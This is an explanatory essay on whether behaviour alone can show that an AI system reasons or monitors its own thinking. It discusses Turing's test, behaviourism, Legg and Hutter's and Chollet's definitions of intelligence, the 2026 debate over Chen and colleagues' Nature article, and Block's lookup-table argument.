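# Can behaviour alone show that an AI system thinks, or knows its own thinking?

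## What the question is and the ideas it rests on

To find out whether an AI system thinks, people usually look at its behaviour, meaning the answers, choices, response times and reports about itself that an observer can record from outside. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists disagree about how much behaviour can show. Their disagreement covers two kinds of claim. The first is that a system has a cognitive property, meaning a capacity such as reasoning, understanding or remembering that explains what it does. The second is that it has metacognition, meaning that it monitors and regulates its own cognitive processes, as a student does when they notice that they have not understood a chapter and read it again.

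Suppose someone asks a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to multiply 17 by 24. The model answers 408 and adds, "I am 90% sure." The answer is correct, but it is less clear whether the model reasoned. It may have multiplied 17 by 20 and by 4 and added the results, or it may have reproduced a line from the text it was trained on. The answer does not show the inner process, which is the steps and states that produced it.

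The remark about being 90% sure is a self-report, which is even harder to interpret. It may depend on something inside the model that tracks how reliable its arithmetic is, or it may only be a phrase that people tend to write after answers of this sort. One exchange cannot show which is true, though a thousand might help. If "90%" follows every answer, the figure doesn't indicate which answers to trust, even if nine in ten are right.

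### Three questions about behaviour

People arguing about such cases often mix up three questions. The first is whether behaviour *defines* a cognitive property, so that reasoning, for example, is nothing more than giving the right sort of answers in the right circumstances. The second is whether behaviour can *prove* that a system has the property, even if the property is something more than behaviour. The third is whether behaviour is *evidence* that the system has the property, making this more likely without guaranteeing it.

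Being able to swim is close to a property that behaviour defines. Someone who crosses the pool unaided can swim, and no discovery about their muscles would overturn that. With pneumonia, behaviour is only evidence. A doctor who hears a cough is right to think pneumonia more likely, but the cough isn't the disease itself, and plenty of people cough without having it. A person can think of reasoning as they do of pneumonia, accepting that behaviour is evidence for it while denying that behaviour defines or proves it.

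Konigsberg (2026), in *Beyond Behavior*, takes roughly this position. Konigsberg reads Turing's test, the 1950 proposal to judge a machine by whether its conversation passes for a person's, as a sufficient condition for intelligence. Konigsberg denies that it is sufficient but keeps behaviour as indispensable evidence. The paper also separates two claims that people often treat as interchangeable. The first is a claim about performance, that GPT-4 (an OpenAI model of 2023) scores 86% on MMLU, a test spanning 57 academic subjects. The second, that GPT-4 has broad language understanding, is a claim about a cognitive property and needs its own support.

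Probability theory gives "evidence" a more exact sense. An observation E supports a hypothesis H over a rival R when E is more probable if H is true than if R is true:

P(E | H) > P(E | R)

The ratio of the two probabilities measures the strength of the support. By Bayes' rule, the odds of H against R after the observation are the odds before it multiplied by this ratio. A model that picked three-digit numbers at random would produce 408 about once in 900 attempts, while a model that could multiply would nearly always produce it, so the correct answer is strong evidence against guessing. A model that had stored the answer would also nearly always produce 408, so the ratio for multiplying against remembering is close to one and the answer barely changes the odds.

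Philosophers call this underdetermination, meaning that the same evidence fits two or more inner processes. For this reason, *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), which proposes a method for interpreting AI performance, treats successful output as only one part of the case that a system has a cognitive property. Further behaviour can sometimes show which process is more likely. The product of two arbitrary eight-digit numbers rarely appears in any text, so a model that reliably gets such products right is unlikely to be recalling them. But its correct answers don't show which of several multiplication methods it uses.

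Not every question about a cognitive property has a yes-or-no answer. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) argues that cognitive capacities lie on a continuum and vary even among people. If that is right, a model that fails a task people find easy may still have the capacity, but to a lesser degree or only under some conditions.

### Cognition and metacognition

Cognition includes learning, retrieving information from memory, solving problems, planning and choosing. People also watch themselves doing these things and adjust as they go (Koriat, 2007, *Metacognitive aspects of memory*). Psychologists class both as metacognition. The developmental psychologist John Flavell, who coined the word in the 1970s, described it in 1979 as knowledge and cognition of cognitive phenomena. Metcalfe and Shimamura (1994) used a shorter description, "knowing about knowing", as the subtitle of their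 edited volume *Metacognition*.

These definitions emphasise knowledge, while other researchers emphasise regulation. Proust (2025), in *Metacognition*, traces the two definitions to conflicting hypotheses. On the first, metacognition is a form of mindreading, the ability to attribute mental states, applied to oneself. A subject's uncertainty then counts as metacognitive only if the subject explicitly judges that it is uncertain. On the second, metacognition works through a feedback loop in which the mind compares its present state with a desired state, acts to reduce the difference and compares again. A feeling of uncertainty can guide this process without any such judgement. The choice of definition affects what counts as evidence, because a child or an animal that skips a question it would have got wrong might satisfy the second definition but not the first.

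In *Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey of research on language models, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) define metacognition as the ability to monitor and regulate one's own cognitive processes. They found no consensus, however, on what the word means when researchers apply it to a model. Some use it for any model that revises its output after feedback. Others require that the model assess its own competence from its internal representations. Two papers can therefore reach opposite conclusions about "metacognition" while agreeing on all the facts.

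The division of metacognition into monitoring and control comes from Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*. They placed ordinary cognitive processes at an object-level and added a meta-level that contains a model of the object-level. In monitoring, information flows up to the meta-level and keeps the model up to date. In control, information flows down to the object-level and starts, continues or stops an activity there. They compared monitoring and control to listening and speaking through a telephone handset. A student learning French vocabulary monitors her learning when she judges that she knows the word for "bridge", and controls it when she moves on to the next card.

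The meta-level must have a model of the object-level, but not the reverse. Two department heads discussing each other's departments exchange plenty of information, but neither is at a meta-level relative to the other. Nelson and Narens also described a spy-like mechanism that receives information about a system but has no power over it, which would be monitoring without control. In the multiplication case, "I am 90% sure" could result from monitoring. If the model also rechecked its working whenever its confidence was low, an observer would have some reason to suspect control.

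Nelson and Narens compared introspection to a telescope. Early astronomers trusted the telescope to show them the heavens as they were, whereas a specialist in optics studies the telescope itself to find out where it is accurate and where it distorts. Nelson and Narens proposed to study introspection in the second way, treating people's reports as data to explain and checking them against something objective, such as a later test. The distortions can be large. In an experiment by Nelson and Leonesio, learners were told to keep studying each item until they were sure they would recall all of them, but they recalled only 49%. This doesn't show that the learners had no metacognition, since a person can monitor their own memory and do it badly. Psychologists have since developed measures of how well confidence follows accuracy, including the M-ratio, which allows for how good the person is at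 the task itself. Similar caution is needed when inferring whether a model has metacognition from its misplaced confidence or its fluent talk about its own uncertainty.

### First-order and second-order processes

A first-order process is about the task or the world. A second-order process represents something about the system's own first-order states.

Two drivers slow down on the same road at dusk. One slows because of fog ahead. The other has twice misjudged the distance to the car in front and slows because she concludes that her eyes are tired. The first driver's decision rests on a fact about the road, and the second's on a fact about her own seeing. Someone watching from a bridge would see two cars slow down, but might be able to tell the drivers apart when the fog lifts, because only the first driver would then have a reason to speed up again.

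The same ambiguity affects the language model. It gets long multiplications wrong more often than short ones, and it could lower its stated confidence just because the numbers are long. Its confidence would then rise and fall with its accuracy, and observers might well call it self-aware, although it had represented only a feature of the question. To show a second-order process, an experimenter needs some sign that the report depends on the system's own state and would change if that state changed while the question stayed the same.

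### Marr's three levels

The question "How does it do that?" can mean several things, which the vision scientist David Marr sorted in 1982 into three levels that cognitive scientists still use. As the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science restates them, the computational level specifies what a system computes and why, the algorithmic level specifies the representations and steps it uses, and the implementational level concerns the physical material that carries out those steps.

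For addition, the task at the computational level is to turn a pair of numbers into their sum, so that 47 and 38 give 85. A child who adds in columns adds 7 and 8 to get 15, writes down 5, carries 1, and then adds 4, 3 and 1 to get 8. Another child might start at 47 and count up 38 steps. The two children compute the same function by different algorithms. A pocket calculator that adds digit by digit and carries follows much the same steps as the first child, but in electronic circuits instead of nerve cells.

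The three correct answers look alike, but the children's mistakes and timing may differ. Forgetting to carry gives 75, while losing count by one gives 84 or 86, and counting takes longer as the second number grows. Behaviour can therefore provide some evidence about the algorithm if the observer records more than whether the answer was right. It is much weaker evidence about the material, since with enough effort an engineer could make almost any device run either procedure.

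Bechtel and Shagrir (2015), in *The non-redundant contributions of Marr's three levels of analysis*, argue that each level contributes something the others cannot, and that researchers should keep them distinct. This applies to any claim that brains and computers "share machinery". Neurons and silicon chips are plainly made of different materials. It is much harder to tell whether a brain and a language model follow similar steps when they do similar things, which is a question about algorithms.

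### What a language model is

A language model is a large neural network, a program that passes numbers through many layers of simple arithmetic. It takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each token that might come next. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the reply is complete. Developers train the network on a vast amount of human writing, adjusting its internal settings so that it gives more probability to the token that actually followed. They usually then train it further, for instance on people's judgements about which of two answers is better. The internal numbers the network computes while processing an input are its activations. Researchers with access to the model can record and change them, which makes a language model's inner workings far easier to study than a brain's. The term "language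 model" has widened with the technology, and van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, also use it for models that handle images, computer code or commands to other software.

This training history affects how strong the model's words are as evidence. Human writing is full of people saying how sure they are, so a network trained to continue it will probably produce similar remarks whether or not it monitors anything. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) examines arguments of this kind, which use facts about how a model generates its outputs to weaken the link between a behaviour and the capacity it seems to reveal. The usual example is a model's report of conscious experience, which descriptions of experience in the training text could explain even if the model has none. Even when such an argument succeeds, it only removes a reason to believe the model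 has the capacity, without giving any reason to believe the model lacks it.

Whether an AI system is conscious, meaning that there is something it is like to be that system, is a separate question. Konigsberg makes this distinction for reasoning. Whether a model combined principles or retrieved a stored pattern is a question about computation, and answering it would not settle whether the model has experiences. The two questions are harder to separate for human metacognition because, according to Proust, some theorists hold that feelings such as confidence are conscious by nature. We can still ask whether a model has information about its own states, and whether it uses it, without first deciding whether the model feels anything.

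### Four positions

Some people hold that measurable behaviour is the only defensible ground for calling anything intelligent. Others hold that intelligence depends on the inner process. In their view, a machine that took every reply from a lookup table, a stored list pairing each possible input with a ready-made output, would not be intelligent however well it conversed. Others reply that AI should be judged by the same standard as people, since nobody can verify metacognition in another person either. A further group claims that brains and computers share the machinery of thought, so similar behaviour has similar causes. *Understanding Large Language Models* gives this view some support by claiming that language models' representations and processing resemble human cognition.

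## The view that behaviour is all the evidence there is

People who hold that behaviour is the only defensible ground for calling anything intelligent usually start from Alan Turing's paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). Turing opened with the question "Can machines think?" but set it aside. He thought it absurd to answer the question from the ordinary meanings of "machine" and "think", because that would amount to running an opinion poll, and he later called it "too meaningless to deserve discussion". Ordinary usage would also have tilted the answer towards no. *Has AI Succeeded?* (Rapaport, 2026) cites dictionary definitions, one of them from 1958, that come close to ruling out a thinking machine.

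Instead of asking whether machines can think, Turing asked whether a digital computer could do well in a game. A man and a woman sit out of sight of an interrogator, who sends both typed questions and has to work out which is the woman. The woman tries to help and the man tries to mislead. The computer then takes the man's place. Because the players only type, their looks and voices make no difference. Turing expected that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes. He didn't think a machine had to succeed at the game to think, since it might think in its own way and still be bad at imitating people.

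Turing also answered an objection that bears on metacognition. In a 1949 lecture, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had said that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt, and know that it had written it. Turing replied that nobody could check this without being the machine, and that the same standard would stop each of us from crediting anyone else with thought. In practice, he said, people follow a "polite convention that everyone thinks".

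Turing then imagined an examiner questioning a machine about its sonnet. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day", and the machine replies that it wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which does scan, and the machine objects that nobody wants to be compared to one. Turing noted that teachers already use oral examinations like this to find out whether a student understands something or has "learnt it parrot fashion". A student who has memorised one good explanation can answer only a few follow-up questions.

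How much such questioning shows depends on the questioner. Rapaport borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between friendly conversation and aggressive probing. Someone who accepts a chatbot's answer as they would a knowledgeable friend's has, in effect, passed it after a friendly conversation, but an expert probing for gaps might fail the same chatbot.

### What behaviourists have claimed

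Critics often call Turing's proposal behaviourist, but people have used that word for several claims. One is methodological behaviourism, a rule about what psychologists should study. John B. Watson, who coined the word "behaviourism", set out the rule in 1913. He proposed that psychologists should study how organisms adjust to their environment and which stimuli lead to which responses. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Behaviorism*, he was reacting against laboratories that relied on trained observers to report their own experience. These laboratories could not reproduce each other's results, and their observers disagreed even about whether people have thoughts without mental images. A psychologist can follow Watson's rule while believing that people have rich inner lives. B. F. Skinner later extended the rule to exclude processes in the nervous system. He objected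 that inner processes were irrelevant to predicting and controlling behaviour, but he did not deny that they exist.

Logical behaviourism is a claim about what mental words mean. On this view, "Ann understands long division" describes only what she would do in various circumstances, such as getting new problems right, noticing a slip in someone else's working and explaining why the remainder matters. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle defended a view of this sort in 1949. A logical behaviourist has to call even a lookup table intelligent if its replies are good enough.

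Turing may not have gone this far. Kenny Easwaran, commenting on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, finds it natural to read Turing, like Ryle, as saying that intelligence consists in behaviour well suited to a range of circumstances. Rapaport reads Turing more cautiously, as describing how people come to judge that something is intelligent, and predicting that by the end of the twentieth century they would speak of thinking machines without expecting to be contradicted.

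Operationalism ties a concept to the procedure for measuring it. The psychologist Edwin Boring gave the best-known example in 1923, when he wrote that intelligence is what the tests test. He meant this as a starting point for research, and it makes clear what researchers are measuring. As a full definition, though, it would count a pupil who stole the answer key as more intelligent than one who did not. It would also mean that two tests with different questions measure different things, so their results could never conflict. AI developers face the same difficulty when they test a model on a collection of benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) observes that people take the combined results as evidence about "general" intelligence, mostly without reference to the literature on human testing, which has its own definition of the term.

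### Defining intelligence by results

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to avoid dependence on any particular test. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and expressed the definition as a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, meaning any rule that picks the next action from everything the agent has observed and done so far. μ is an environment, which responds to each action with a new observation and a numerical reward. Σ_μ is a sum over all the environments that a computer could simulate, except those where the total reward could exceed 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in μ. K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. Υ(π) is the agent's overall score.

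The factor 2^(−K(μ)) gives simple environments more weight. An environment whose shortest program is 10 bits long has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that needs 20 bits has about one in a million. An agent whose expected reward in the first environment is half of what is available adds about 0.0005 to its score. But there are far more complex environments than simple ones, so an agent that handles only a few simple cases still misses much of the available score.

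The formula leaves out how the agent chooses, so two agents that would act alike in every situation get the same score. Nobody can compute the score exactly, because no program can find the shortest program for every environment. Testers can also observe an agent in only a few environments, and must estimate how it would do in the rest. Even someone who accepts a purely behavioural definition therefore has to consider whether the agent memorised its answers or worked them out, because that matters to the estimate.

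François Chollet, an AI researcher, objected that good results can come from preparation. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Roughly, his measure divides the difficulty of the generalisation by the sum of the system's prior knowledge and experience, then averages over tasks. Suppose two students score 80% in a Portuguese exam, one after a month's study and the other after ten years in Lisbon. Their exam papers look alike, but Chollet's measure would rank the first student higher. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* summarises his argument as saying that a developer can make a system skilled with enough training data without giving it any general ability to reason.

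Chollet's measure therefore requires information that a system's outputs don't contain. That information could come from outside the system, such as from a developer's records of what a model trained on. A commenter on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) made a related complaint about the memory and energy that AI systems use. The commenter wrote that comparing their performance with a person's is like firing a projectile from a huge cannon, comparing its path with a bird's and announcing that we have achieved flight.

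### The argument from accumulated behaviour

The Leiter Reports discussion was about a February 2026 *Nature* article, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, in which Chen, Belkin and colleagues argued that current language models have general intelligence. They used a common informal definition, on which a generally intelligent system can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. They set no exact threshold, because people can recognise clear cases without one. For example, humans have general intelligence and a pocket calculator doesn't, although the calculator is far better at arithmetic.

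Chen and colleagues next removed requirements for general intelligence that no individual person meets, such as perfect knowledge or mastery of every field. They also denied that a generally intelligent system must work the way a brain does. In an article for the University of California, Erika Johnson describes how they then sorted the evidence into levels of increasing difficulty. The lowest, which they called the Turing-test level, requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert level includes gold-medal performance at olympiads and solving doctoral-level problems in several fields. The superhuman level includes revolutionary discoveries, which few people ever make. Chen and colleagues hold that the leading models meet the first two levels, and conclude that if individual people have general intelligence, so do these models.

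The best-known result for conversation comes from Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). Each judge exchanged typed messages with a person and a program for five minutes and then decided which was the person. Judges chose GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, in 73% of trials when it had been told to play a shy young person who knew internet culture and used slang, and in 36% without those instructions. Guessing would give 50%. They chose ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, in 23%. The instructions changed the model's manner far more than its knowledge, so the 73% is better evidence that a model can pass for a person in casual chat than that it can reason. Chen and colleagues need the mathematics and science results to support the claim about reasoning.

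They then argue from behaviour to intelligence. We judge whether other people understand something by how those people talk and solve problems, they argue, without looking into anyone's brain. No single test is decisive, but the evidence accumulates. They want machines to be judged the same way. This has the form of an inference to the best explanation, in which someone accepts a hypothesis because it explains the evidence better than its rivals do. A few correct answers might be lucky or memorised, but luck and memory are poor explanations of success on new problems in many unrelated fields.

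Commenting on Daily Nous, the philosopher Patrick Lin suspected on a quick look that Chen and colleagues' argument depended on behaviourism. But the argument is an inference to the best explanation, and it posits an inner cause, a general ability that produces the successes. A logical behaviourist would have no such cause to infer, because the successes and the disposition to repeat them would already be the intelligence. The psychologist Edward Tolman reasoned in the same way as Chen and colleagues when he proposed in 1948 that animals form a "cognitive map" of routes and places, which then determines what they do. His evidence was behaviour, but the map was inside the animal. If general ability is likewise an inner cause, a discovery about a model's inner process could count for or against it. Chen and colleagues can then say that behaviour is enough to justify attributing general ability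 to a model, but not that it is the only possible evidence.

Chen and colleagues do come close to logical behaviourism when they answer the objection that language models lack a world model, meaning an internal representation of how things are and how they work. They reply that a system has a world model as long as it can say how things would turn out under different conditions. This turns a claim about what is inside the system into a claim about which questions it can answer. The definition is convenient for them, but it won't satisfy a critic who doubts that right answers require an internal representation.

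Their other replies mostly appeal to how we treat people. They answer the objection that models make up facts by pointing out that people also have false memories and assert them confidently. They answer the objection that models have no body by arguing that we would consider an alien intelligent even if it spoke to us only by radio. They accept that current models don't set their own goals, but deny that intelligence requires it, comparing the models to an oracle that answers only when consulted.

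They disagree with Chollet about learning, arguing that although models need far more examples than children do, a chess master who took ten years to reach a given standard plays as well as one who took a year. This is a fair reply if the question is how well someone plays today. It is weaker if the question is how well they will cope with an unfamiliar game, which is what Chollet's measure is for. Elisa Freschi, another commenter on Daily Nous, took the difference in the number of examples needed as a sign of different processes. She suggested that a baby recognises a pattern, while a language model relies on the amount of data.

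### Published replies

Several critics began with how Chen and colleagues define intelligence. Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, distinguished what intelligence is from how we could tell that something has it, and accused them of assuming what they needed to prove. Daniel Story noted on Daily Nous that they define general intelligence by what humans can do and then dismiss the demand for bodily skills as biased towards humans. The blog post *Turing cycles* questioned whether there is one thing to define. It calls human-level intelligence a "grab bag of abilities", so the answer to the question in Chen and colleagues' title could be yes for some abilities and no for others. This matters for the inference to the best explanation because a collection of separate abilities, and not only a single general one, would explain success in many fields.

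The philosopher Tim Maudlin accepted that we infer intelligence because it best explains behaviour, but argued that the inference must take account of everything else we know. He compared it to judging at a glance that something in a grocery store is a fruit. A glance is normally enough, but if we learned that many people had been making convincing imitation fruit, we would be right to look harder. We know that engineers built language models from human writing and that the models did not grow up or go to school, so in Maudlin's view the same answers are weaker evidence of intelligence in a machine than in an unaided person.

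Under Bayes' rule, Maudlin can be right in two ways. The odds of intelligence may be lower for a machine before it answers anything, and a machine trained on most of the internet may be able to produce a good answer without intelligence. Either would weaken the conclusion, but behaviour would still be evidence. Harder tests could make up some of the difference, as when a shopper cuts the fruit open or tastes it. But Maudlin goes further and denies that any output could be enough on its own.

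Vannacci (2026) argued in a letter to *Nature*, *AI and the human mind*, that the comparison with people fails because only the human mind is a black box. We have no alternative explanation of people's cognitive behaviour, but we know the mechanism behind language models' behaviour, which is statistical optimisation of token prediction. Vannacci wrote that to establish general intelligence, we would need evidence that this mechanism cannot fully account for the behaviour.

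That requirement is too strong. Token prediction is the task that developers trained the network to do. We can't infer from the task which steps the network learned to use, and a network that had learned to reason would still be predicting tokens. Leon Bergen, one of Chen's co-authors, similarly says that researchers built highly capable systems without understanding why they succeeded. If neuroscientists gave a complete account of how the brain produces speech, we would not conclude that people had never been intelligent.

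Another reply appeared in *Nature* and, at greater length, online. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus accuse Chen and colleagues of weakening the term "artificial general intelligence". They trace the original idea to definitions such as Legg and Hutter's, which emphasise flexible success in new circumstances, and argue that benchmarks measure something narrower. They add that very different processes can produce similar behaviour. In a 1964 study, pigeons learned to distinguish photographs with people in them from photographs without, including photographs they had never seen. This is little evidence that pigeons can reason flexibly about people.

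Quattrociocchi and colleagues' main evidence about language models is an experiment on judging the reliability of news sources. Models often gave the same final verdicts as human evaluators. When the evidence was thin or mixed, however, people often lowered their confidence or withheld a firm judgement, while models tended to remain confident. The researchers conclude that behavioural similarity alone gives no insight into the underlying process. But the difference in confidence is also behavioural, which is a reason to collect more kinds of behaviour than final verdicts. Van Duijn and colleagues report a similar mismatch, in which what models say is sometimes badly aligned with what they do as agents. Someone who relies on behaviour can accept all of these findings and count them against the models.

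### The mimicry trap

Defenders of behavioural evidence complain that sceptics change their criteria whenever a machine meets them. In *The Mimicry Trap*, the neurobiologist Gilestro develops this complaint into a general argument, describing a trap with three parts. A person is already committed to the view that some entity cannot have a certain ability. The entity then behaves in a way that would normally count as evidence of the ability. The person reclassifies the behaviour as imitation and so keeps the original view. Each part can be reasonable on its own, and the person is trapped only when no possible evidence could change their mind.

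Gilestro's historical example is Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved African woman who published accomplished poetry in 1773. Eighteen prominent men in Boston questioned her and signed a statement that she had written it. Thomas Jefferson still denied that she was a poet, and Gilestro argues that no poem could have persuaded him. Gilestro compares only the form of the argument, and does not liken the wrongs done to enslaved people to anything at issue with AI. Researchers who study animals have made the same mistake. Bumblebees learned to roll a ball to a target by watching others, and then chose a nearer ball than the one they had seen moved. Sceptics still put their behaviour down to reflexes and simple rules.

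Gilestro proposes checking whether a sceptic has fallen into the trap by asking what a system would have to do to change the sceptic's mind. A good answer describes a test that someone could run and applies the same standard to people and animals, and the sceptic commits to it before seeing the result. Vannacci's demand for behaviour that the mechanism cannot explain seems to fall short, since no experiment could meet it if every step of a system's behaviour has some physical cause. Quattrociocchi and colleagues do better, because they name abilities that researchers can test, such as reliability under uncertainty and success in unfamiliar settings. They in turn accuse Chen and colleagues of moving the criteria, by making general intelligence easier to achieve.

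Gilestro accepts evidence about mechanism as well as behaviour. Turing ignored mechanism on purpose, which made sense in 1950, when nobody could predict how a thinking machine might work. Researchers can now examine a network's internal representations, and Gilestro wants that evidence to count whether it supports or weakens the case that the machine is intelligent. Gilestro objects to ignoring the mechanism when the behaviour is impressive and bringing it up only to resist calling the machine intelligent.

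### GPT-6 Astra and ARC-AGI-3

A result from September 2026 shows how much interpretation a behavioural score can need. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles, similar to simple video games, in which players get no instructions and must discover the goal by exploring. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, created it. People can solve all of the puzzles. When the test came out in March 2026, the best AI score was about 0.5%. In September the foundation reported, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, that OpenAI's new model had scored 62.7% and 99.9% with two different harnesses. A harness is the software that passes a model information and carries out its actions. The lower score came from the standard harness that the foundation uses to compare models from different companies. The harness behind the higher score used features OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps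 in view during a long task.

The two scores don't conflict under Legg and Hutter's definition, which counts anything that turns observations into actions as an agent. Astra with one harness and Astra with the other are different agents, so anyone who claims that "Astra" has general intelligence needs to specify which one they mean. Gilestro also sees this difficulty, and attributes intelligence mainly to complete systems with their tools and memory. To find out how much the OpenAI harness contributes, researchers could run weaker models with it. If those models also improved greatly, much of Astra's improvement would be due to the harness. If they stayed near zero, the harness would seem to help only models that can already do the work. This evidence would still be behavioural, but researchers would have to separate the harness from the model to get it.

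Chollet's question about preparation also remains open, because neither percentage shows how much practice on similar puzzles went into the model's training. The foundation says it is not claiming that Astra has artificial general intelligence. Chollet had already written in December 2024, about an earlier version of the test, that passing it would not amount to achieving general intelligence, so this does not seem to be the shifting of criteria that Gilestro describes. Failing the test can still be evidence that a system lacks general intelligence, even if passing doesn't prove that it has it. Anyone who cited the 0.5% in March as a reason for doubt should therefore have become less doubtful in September, and how much less depends on which of the two scores they think describes the model.

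## The view that what happens inside decides

Legg and Hutter's formula gives the same score to any two agents that would act alike in every situation. The philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), argued that one of two such agents could be fully intelligent while the other had no intelligence at all. Block's view, which he called psychologism, is that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the character of the information processing that produces it. By "intelligent" he meant having thought or reason, not being cleverer than somebody else.

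### The definition Block attacked

Block wanted to refute the best version of behaviourism he could find, so he began by repairing the Turing test. If intelligence were defined as passing the test, nobody could ask whether a machine had passed by luck or failed for an irrelevant reason, so he replaced passing with a disposition to pass. He also removed the judge, because a sharp judge might fail an intelligent machine for its machine-like style, while a gullible one might pass ELIZA, a program whose inventor's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it privately. In the judge's place, Block supposed for the sake of argument that someone could define a "sensible" reply without mentioning intelligence. He doubted that anyone could, and called the assumption an enormous concession to behaviourism.

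The last repair deals with pretence. Philosophers had objected to behaviourist accounts of pain by imagining perfect actors who might always hide their pain, or fake pain they never feel. Likewise, an intelligent person who is playing stupid has no disposition to reply sensibly, but still has the capacity. Perfectly faking intelligence looks impossible, because it would seem to require intelligence. Under Block's final definition, a system has conversational intelligence if it has the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks.

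### The machine

Suppose the test lasts an hour. A person can type only so much in that time, so the number of possible conversations is enormous but finite. A team of programmers lists them all and keeps those in which the second speaker makes sense. When the judge types a remark, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the second line. When the judge responds, the machine finds the conversations that begin with the three lines so far and prints the fourth line of one of them.

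Block also described the machine as a tree. For each possible opening remark the programmers write one reply, and for each possible response to that reply they write another. They keep the replies consistent by imagining a particular person. In *The Mind as the Software of the Brain* (1995), Block chose his Aunt Bubbles, whose strange nephew has brought her to a keyboard to answer questions. If the judge asks her to explain general relativity, she might tell the judge to ask her nephew, the professor. If the judge types gibberish, she might say that her nephew warned her about weird messages.

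The machine satisfies the repaired definition, because it has a sensible reply ready for whatever the judge types. But Block thought it had the intelligence of a toaster. He compared it to a man, Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Jones seems like a genius until we learn his method. Likewise, the cleverness we admire in the machine belongs to the programmers who wrote its replies.

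For Block, the machine's basic defect is that its processing is of the most elementary sort, not that its intelligence comes from its programmers. He added in a footnote that it would be just as unintelligent if the table had come into existence by a cosmic accident, with no programmers. He could not say exactly what richer processing intelligence requires, and suggested only that it might involve abstract principles of learning and problem solving. He didn't think he needed to say more, since we could reject a definition of life that implied paper clips were alive even if we didn't know what life is.

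Block argued only that at least one kind of processing cannot make behaviour intelligent. He did not require a machine to think as people do. He thought that if we traded with Martians, enjoyed their films and then found that their minds worked quite differently from ours, it would be chauvinism to decide that they had never been intelligent. Chen and colleagues can therefore deny that general intelligence requires a brain-like process without disagreeing with Block.

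### Objections to the machine

Block answered several objections in advance. One was that he had merely given "intelligent" a new meaning. He replied that the chess example shows a performance can look intelligent without being so, even in the ordinary sense of the word. Another was that his reasoning would credit every machine's intelligence to its programmers. He disagreed because programmers who gave a machine general mechanisms for learning would not have thought of its answers themselves. This distinction matters for language models, whose developers choose the training method and the data but do not write a reply for each conversation.

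Block wasn't sure what he would say if people turned out to work like his machine. If the word "intelligence" refers to whatever goes on in human heads, he would have to admit that the machine was intelligent. But he compared the question to asking an atheist, "What if you turned out to be God?" The atheist can agree that God would exist in that case without giving up atheism. Block added that the evidence from psychology is overwhelmingly against the idea that people search stored conversations.

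Another objection is that the programmers need to know how long the test will last, so a test of unpredictable length might defeat them. Block replied that people die, so nobody could pass a test lasting five hundred years. The objector can respond that people could go on indefinitely if they had unlimited memory and never lost interest, whereas the table would still run out. Block accepted that this may well be true. But to state it, the objector has to distinguish a person's language mechanisms from their memory and motivation, and those are facts about the inner process.

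Hanoch Ben-Yami, in *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005), agreed that the machine lacks intelligence, but he attributed this to its linguistic behaviour rather than its inner process. He compared the machine to a man who courts someone with romantic poetry, reciting lines that a friend whispers to him rather than composing them. On this account, Block's example even supports a version of behaviourism, and for the purposes of psychology there could be "chaos inside", a phrase Ben-Yami took from Wittgenstein.

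Much depends on what "behaviour" includes. We ordinarily treat reciting and composing as different activities. But a judge who sees only the typed words cannot tell them apart, so if behaviour means what an observer can record from outside, the machine and Aunt Bubbles behave alike. To classify the machine's replies as recitation, we have to know where they came from. The machine produced by accident is an even harder case for Ben-Yami, because nobody supplied its replies. If it too lacks intelligence, the simplicity of its processing seems the better explanation.

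A behaviourist could instead accept that the machine is intelligent. Nothing in Block's argument makes this contradictory, but few people want to credit a device with thought or reason when all it does is match one string of characters to another.

### How big the table would be

Nobody could build the machine, an objection Block also considered. He used the psychologist George Miller's estimate that English has about 10^30 grammatical sentences of 20 words. If 10^15 of them make sense and an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences, there are (10^15)^100, or 10^1,500, possible conversations.

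The calculation for a language model is similar. Suppose that it uses 50,000 different tokens and that a conversation is 1,000 tokens long, which is a few pages of text. The number of possible sequences is

50,000^1,000 ≈ 10^4,699

The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. If each atom could store one sequence, the universe would have too few atoms to store every possible sequence of 18 tokens, which is about one sentence.

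Most of those sequences are nonsense, and Block's tree needs only one reply to each message, but the tree would still be enormous. If the judge writes half of the tokens, it must allow for 50,000^500 possible contributions from the judge, or about 10^2,349. Even if the judge had only two plausible choices at each token, there would be 2^500 possibilities, or about 3 × 10^150. Block suggested limiting the conversation to Basic English, which has 850 words, but a judge could still type a sequence of 500 words in about 10^1,465 ways.

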